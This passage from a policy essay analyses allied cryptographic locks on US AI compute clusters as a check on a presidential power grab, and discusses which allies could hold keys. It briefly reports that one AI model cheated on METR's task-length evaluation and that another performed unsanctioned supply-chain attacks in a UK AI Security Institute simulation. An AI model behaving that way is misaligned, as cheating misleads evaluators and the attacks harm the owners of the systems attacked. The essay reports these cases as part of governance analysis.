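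Anyone challenging a withdrawal in court would also need standing, which means showing that the withdrawal had injured them in particular. Members of the House who sued over the ABM Treaty lost partly because they lacked it. An early version of the NATO law would have let either house of Congress authorise a lawsuit, but the final version left this out. A bill introduced in September 2026, the NATO Shield Act, would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*).

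A law on allied keys could copy the restriction on leaving NATO and include the right to sue. Leaving a treaty also doesn't repeal the statutes that go with it. American companies would still be legally required to use locked chips after the treaty ended, although the president's own officials would have to enforce that requirement.

Chips already in use would still need allied signatures after the United States withdrew, so the treaty would have to say when the allies must release the locks. If they had to do so as soon as the notice period ended, a president could escape the veto just by waiting. But American negotiators would be unlikely to accept locks that the allies never had to release, because the United States would still be subject to the treaty after leaving it. As a compromise, the allies could release the locks only after Congress had voted for the withdrawal.

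### How much changes in six months

When Bush left the ABM Treaty, the United States had no national missile defence, and it installed the first interceptor missile in Alaska two years later. A president leaving a treaty on AI compute would already have the clusters and could use them as soon as the allies released the locks.

AI can also change a lot during a notice period. The testing organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, in terms of the time skilled people need for them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with faster growth since 2024. The table combines those rates with the growth in computing power that Epoch AI found.

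| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity at the largest site | 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Length of tasks, 2019–2025 trend | 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Length of tasks, trend since 2024 | 3 to 5 months | 2.3 to 4 times | 5 to 16 times |

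The task figures have wide margins of error, and measurement has become harder. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports estimates ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Britain's cyber tests give a cruder comparison. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from sometimes breaking into a weakly defended network to reliably breaking into a hardened one.

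At these rates, the allies' power would shrink quickly after an exit. Suppose the old chips stayed locked, but companies bought only unlocked ones from the day the treaty ended. If total computing power kept doubling every nine months, unlocked chips would provide 37% of the total after six months and 60% after a year.

A longer notice period would help. If it had to run past the next presidential inauguration, a president who gave notice would have to win re-election to benefit lawfully from withdrawing. But American negotiators would object to being tied for up to four years to rules written for much weaker AI.

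### Occupying a cluster

A president who seized the clusters might claim the legal authority to do so. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The managers stayed at work under government orders, and steel production continued. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, and Truman returned the mills.

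The government could take over a data centre in much the same way. It could surround the building, control its electricity and order the staff to keep working or replace them. But unlike a steel mill, the data centre would have locks that foreign governments control. If those locks worked as intended, occupying the building would give the government only part of what it needed.

| Design | What the government could use | What it would still lack |
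|---|---|---|
| Signed jobs | Jobs the allies had already approved | Permission to start a new large job |
| Expiring licences | Whatever was left on the current licences, perhaps several days | Any use of the chips after that |
| Model weights in pieces | The chips, with any other model it had | The stored model, unless enough allies helped to decrypt it |
| Clusters on allied soil | The clusters at home | The machines abroad |

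The locks are unlikely to hold forever against a government that has the machines, the engineers and plenty of time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn that physical access would drastically weaken the guarantees of one of their schemes, which checks all data moving through a data centre. They add that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

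They are more optimistic about detecting interference. Cameras, radar, and sound and motion sensors could show that someone was tampering with the hardware without revealing what the chips were computing. The United States and its allies would install and monitor these sensors together. Occupying troops could switch the sensors off, but the allies would notice that the signals had stopped.

### Copies of the model and chips without locks

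Every design is weaker if the government has copied the decrypted model while it was in use, because a stolen copy never expires. Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a data centre with one key from each side, so that neither could read a copied file alone. This would protect files outside the data centre only while the encryption hardware remained secure.

If all the large clusters had locks, someone who stole the model would have to run it on whatever unlocked hardware was available, which might be enough. If the locked clusters could run ten million copies of a human-level system, unlocked hardware with 1% of their capacity could run 100,000. An ally's key over the chips and its share of the model's decryption key therefore protect each other, but a president who had both a copy of the model and unlocked chips could run it without the ally's key or share.

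A president who planned ahead could build clusters outside the scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them through inspections and the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre parts. Inspectors could also check building plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. But if developers learn to train models across many small sites, there may be no large cluster to find. Harack and colleagues assume this will happen so that their plans still work if it does.

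Military bases would be the hardest places to check, because inspectors might see other secrets there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. A treaty could require this for all frontier compute, including the Pentagon's. Breaking the rule would then be suspicious, whatever the computers were used for.

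### Promises that a later president would keep

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Allies worried about a power grab in Washington would face the same two problems. First, a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, governments change, so a president who can be trusted to keep a promise may be succeeded by one who can't.

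In the paper's simplest model, a government that breaks its promise gains V from dominating others and suffers a penalty m. An aggressive government keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Losses that the government bears whether or not it breaks the promise don't deter it, because it could accept them, wait until it was strong enough and then break the promise. A large enough penalty would make both peaceful and aggressive governments keep their word, but because both would be willing to sign, the allies could not tell from a signature which kind of government they were dealing with.

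For a president trying to seize power, V is the value of ruling the United States indefinitely, and hardly any penalty could match that. MacAskill's milder plan, in which eight allies could together destroy 15% of the project's chips, would impose far too small a penalty. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which make an action impossible instead of penalizing it. A working consent key would be much closer to a foreclosure guarantee, because it would deny the president the computing power.

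They consider such guarantees very hard to achieve, partly because the other side would have to know that no secret AI systems existed. They also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States attacks first. They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. Any party to that deal could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

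But an imperfect promise can still be useful. Patell and Guest argue that rivals who are unsure of American intentions may need only a little more confidence, and only until they have caught up. Similarly, an allied key that worked for four years and then failed could still have stopped one president from seizing power.

### Would clusters abroad hold the United States to its word?

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a significant number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely because the United States would still benefit from the chips.

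The United States might try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw the United States break its promise, so the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target. In a power grab at home, a president would have to move against Congress and the host countries on the same night, which would be very difficult if the chips were spread across eight allies.

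However, a president might accept the loss. If half of all frontier compute were abroad, losing it would set the United States back by one doubling, or about nine months at the recent growth rate of chip sales. Rebuilding would take longer if allies also stopped supplying chips. Nine months would matter a great deal if the president needed all the clusters immediately, but much less if the half at home were enough.

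The host would also need real control of the site. Australia has hosted Pine Gap, a joint intelligence base near Alice Springs, since 1970, but local regulators have little say over its technical work. If they had as little say over an American data centre, the host might not know what was running there. Voters in some allied countries might object to a large American facility that their government couldn't inspect.

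The opposite risk is that a host takes a cluster when the United States has done nothing wrong. Even a cautious government may intervene in a foreign company on its soil. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order letting it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production to China. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which threatened European carmakers with shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

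If eight allies hosted equal shares of half of all frontier compute, one that seized the clusters on its soil would get about 6% of the total. That would not let it dominate anyone, but it could demand a lot in return for them. The United States could reduce this danger by requiring its own signature, as well as the host's, for work on clusters abroad. A host that seized the machines could then only keep them idle. MacAskill's six-of-nine rule lacks this protection because it doesn't require an American signature.

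### What a delay could buy

An allied lock could be worth having for the delay it causes, even if a government that held the chips would eventually defeat it. Burglar-resistant safes work on the same principle. Manufacturers rate them by how long they withstand skilled people with tools, often 15 or 30 minutes, and the buyer expects guards to arrive before the safe opens.

Delay is already a goal of nuclear agreements. The 2015 deal with Iran was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Other countries would have used that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack.

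How long a lock needs to hold depends on who has to respond. A lock that holds for a few days might be enough to defeat an open coup, since Yoon's attempt in South Korea collapsed in about six hours. A court might need two months, as in Truman's case. If Congress could still meet, it could cut off money or impeach the president within weeks. Allies could stop deliveries of new chips at once.

The breach also has to be visible. If troops surrounded several data centres and the allies' sensors stopped reporting, a judge or an army officer would have something definite to respond to, whereas a secret change to a model's instructions might leave no visible sign. The president could still claim to be protecting the clusters from a cyberattack. The treaty could anticipate that excuse by letting the government guard the buildings in an emergency while forbidding it to remove the allies' inspectors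 or open the hardware.

Allied locks would work best early in a power grab, while judges could still rule against the president and officers could still refuse orders. If the president had already captured the courts, Congress and the army, nobody at home would be left to use the delay the locks created.

Nobody knows how long any of these locks would hold, because nobody has built one for a frontier cluster. The allies could find out by giving sample chips to teams of engineers and timing how long they take to break in. Harack and colleagues suggest bounties for finding flaws, with larger rewards as the design matures. The allies would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of AI, because a lock that took engineers two months to break might take them much less time with help from better models.

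## Which allies should hold keys?

No obvious candidate is strong in every respect that matters. Britain has the best technical staff but depends heavily on Washington. The Netherlands makes machines that the United States needs but could suffer badly if it withheld them. A small group of allies with different weaknesses therefore looks safer than any single ally.

### Five tests for a key holder

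1. It supplies something the leading state needs and can't soon replace, because otherwise a president could cancel the arrangement at little cost.
2. It has low exposure to American retaliation, because a government that fears for its defence or its exports may sign whatever it receives.
3. Its democratic institutions are stable, because a government that is dismantling its own democracy may side with a usurper.
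4. It can protect its key and the secrets it receives, because a thief could use the key to forge consent and a leak would give Washington a good reason to end the scheme.
5. It has the technical skill to judge a request, because a government that can't recognise a suspicious job will either approve everything or obstruct everything.

The table applies these tests to eleven candidates. The democracy scores, out of ten, are from the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 index, which gave the United States 7.85. The percentages are the approximate share of each candidate's goods exports that went to the United States in 2024, before the 2025 tariffs. Secure custody is the hardest to measure, because governments don't publish their weaknesses and a known breach may only mean that a country was honest about it.

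| Candidate | What the US needs from it | Exposure to Washington | Democracy score | Keeping secrets | Judging requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Little it can't replace | Shared intelligence, American-made nuclear missiles; 16% | 8.34 | Long experience with nuclear and intelligence secrets | AISI, the leading allied institute |
| Netherlands | The only EUV lithography machines | American parts in those machines; 5% | 9.00 | Police data stolen in 2024, probably by a foreign state | Expertise in chipmaking |
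| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | About 50,000 US troops; 20% | 8.48 | Clearances for economic secrets began in 2025 | Safety institute since 2024 |
| South Korea | About four-fifths of fast memory for AI chips | Over 20,000 US troops; 19% | 7.75 | Ten-month breach at the foreign ministry | Safety institute since 2024 |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | About 35,000 US troops; 10% | 8.73 | Russia intercepted an air force call in 2024 | Large cyber security agency |
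| France | Little it can't replace | Has its own nuclear weapons; 8% | 7.99 | Long experience with nuclear secrets | Institute since 2025; home of Mistral |
| Canada | Energy and minerals | 76% | 8.69 | Intelligence partner; data theft in 2026 | Safety institute since 2024; home of the AI company Cohere |
| Australia | Minerals and the Pine Gap base | Defence treaty, submarine purchases; 5% | 8.85 | Intelligence partner | Institute announced in 2025 |
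| New Zealand | Almost nothing | No US defence guarantee since 1986; 12% | 9.61 | Intelligence partner | Would lean on its partners |
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI chips | American arms and support against China; 23% | 8.78 | 64 people charged with spying for China in 2024 | Expertise in chipmaking |
| European Union | Its members' suppliers and a large market | Most members rely on NATO; 21% of exports outside the bloc | No score | 27 governments share its secrets | AI Office with legal powers |

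South Korea's low score partly reflects President Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law, for which the Constitutional Court removed him four months later. But a country that has just defeated a power grab may be quicker than most to recognise one abroad. The country also has more technical skill than the table shows. According to figures that Brookings cites, South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

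An ally without a chokepoint could gain leverage by hosting clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure would give a country influence, if it could credibly threaten to take that infrastructure offline. In their model of ten possible locations, Canada ranks fourth for the value of a new data centre, behind the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Germany comes last because projects there take the longest.

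### What allied experts can examine today

Of the allies, Britain comes closest to having the technical staff a key holder would need, in its AI Security Institute (AISI). American companies let AISI test some models before release, and it can sometimes switch off the models' protections, which an ordinary customer cannot do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, in which the institute disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

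However, the companies can withdraw this access at any time. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the second model in a month that it had not submitted, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

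The White House reversed its request after 17 days of lobbying by Britain's AI minister. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain can again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During those 17 days, Britain lost information while the companies could carry on as usual. If the models had needed a British signature to run, withholding information would also have delayed the companies, giving Washington a reason to restore access sooner.

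Other allies have similar institutes, but few have much power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places without a frontier developer and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies can act on what they discover. Only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. It can therefore demand information that Britain has to request, although the paper cites Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

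Allies could also pool their expertise. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier models, partly through their intelligence channels. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A joint team could advise several key holders, including small countries such as New Zealand.

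Besides testing finished models, key holders would have to judge training runs and the orders a model follows. For that, allies would need inspectors inside American data centres.

### Trusted partners and indispensable suppliers

The tests conflict because the allies that Washington trusts most are often the ones with the most to lose by upsetting it. Britain's nuclear submarines carry missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Both countries are used to handling American secrets, but neither supplies anything as hard to replace as an EUV machine.

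The countries with chokepoints have more bargaining power, but most of them rely on American protection. In 2024 Japan, Germany and South Korea hosted the three largest American military deployments abroad. Washington could also retaliate against Japan's AI industry by holding up chips for Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories. Brookings reports that Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

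New Zealand has almost no leverage, yet it has refused an important American request. In 1985 it turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The next year, the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships and made it law in 1987. It could do without American protection because it had no threatening neighbour, unlike Japan and South Korea.

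An ally like New Zealand could use a consent key to block a computing job even if it had no leverage over Washington. Leverage matters more when a president threatens to remove the locks. A treaty could give keys to the allies least exposed to retaliation and commit the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to stop supplying chips and equipment if Washington disabled the locks. But those three would be risking their own industries over other countries' decisions, so they would probably want keys too.

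### MacAskill's nine founders

The founders in MacAskill's Forethought plan are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and four chip suppliers. His choices meet the tests for secure custody and leverage, but he doesn't separately consider which allies could withstand American retaliation.

France would be a strong candidate by that test. It has its own nuclear weapons, and it refused to host Jupiter missiles, defied the pipeline sanctions in 1982 and closed its airspace to American bombers in 1986. But the same record would make Washington reluctant to give France a key. A more independent ally might also be more willing to use its veto to bargain for unrelated concessions.

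MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still become an ordinary member, and his draft treaty invites it under the name Chinese Taipei. His reason makes sense for a project meant to include much of the world, but it is weaker if the main aim is to prevent a power grab in Washington, because Chinese membership would do little to prevent one.

There are good reasons not to give Taiwan a key. It depends on American weapons to deter an invasion, so it would find it very hard to refuse an American president. If China invaded, it might capture Taiwan's key. The United States also has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which would complicate a treaty. But Taiwanese factories would probably have to build the allies' locks into the chips, so the other countries should offer Taiwan something for its help, such as guaranteed access to the models.

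MacAskill concedes that his group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions. The nine countries contain about 9% of the world's people, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Other countries could buy shares, and any with more than 1% of the investment would have a board seat, but they would not hold part of the decryption key.

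The narrow membership could also make the veto less reliable. Eight rich American allies get much of their information from the same sources and fear many of the same threats, so a false story that convinced one might convince the others. A country such as Brazil might judge a request differently. In 2025 the United States imposed 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup, but Brazil's Supreme Court still convicted him. But the United States would be less likely to accept Brazil than Britain as a key holder.

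### One ally, a small group or a rotating panel

If only one ally held a key, Britain would be the natural choice. Its AI Security Institute could help it answer quickly, and few people would need to see American secrets. But an American president would then need to persuade or frighten only one government. Britain agreed to the atomic bombing of Japan without much scrutiny, and nobody else could have corrected its mistake. A single holder could also delay lawful work whenever it wanted a concession.

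A small mixed group is harder to control because its members depend on the United States in different ways. Its voting rule should preserve that advantage, but under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, a president could get enough signatures from the four intelligence partners and one supplier. The treaty could require at least two of the five allied signatures to come from the supply-chain countries. A small group's main weakness is that its members may all wait for someone else to refuse first. It would also take longer than a single ally to reach an agreement.

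A rotating panel would draw a few key holders at random from a larger pool. A president would not know far in advance whom to pressure, but could wait for a friendly panel. Suppose the pool has ten allies, and the president has won over four. If a new panel of three took over each month and two signatures were enough, there would be a one in three chance each month that the panel included at least two of those four, and a 91% chance of this happening at least once within six months. If all ten allies held keys permanently and six signatures were required, the four would not be enough.

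Temporary power also attracts bribes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. Each new panel would also need time to learn the job. Random rotation would suit the inspectors better than the key holders, because it would make inspectors harder to bribe without letting a president wait for a favourable vote.

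A fixed mixed group seems the best of the three arrangements. MacAskill's eight allies plus France would be a reasonable starting point, with a joint technical team to help members that lack their own experts.

### What allies would want in return

Allies would probably ask first for guaranteed access to frontier models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly they could lose access. Even the chokepoint coalition that guywj supports would bargain for guaranteed access rather than a veto over American clusters.

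MacAskill's plan offers members a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. Even countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its models if they agreed not to train frontier models. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

An ally might later trade its veto for better access, much as Britain gave up its say over the atomic bomb. The United States could also threaten to withdraw access from any ally that refused consent. Keeping copies of the models on allied soil would reduce that risk for a while, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the copies fall behind without regular updates from the developer.

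No allied government appears to have publicly asked for a veto over American compute. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries called at the United Nations for binding safety measures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. Canada's prime minister signed that call. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in November Canada also joined a declaration on AI safety and security with other countries and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

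An ally that wanted a veto might ask for it in private, because Washington has already threatened tariffs over much milder rules for American technology companies.
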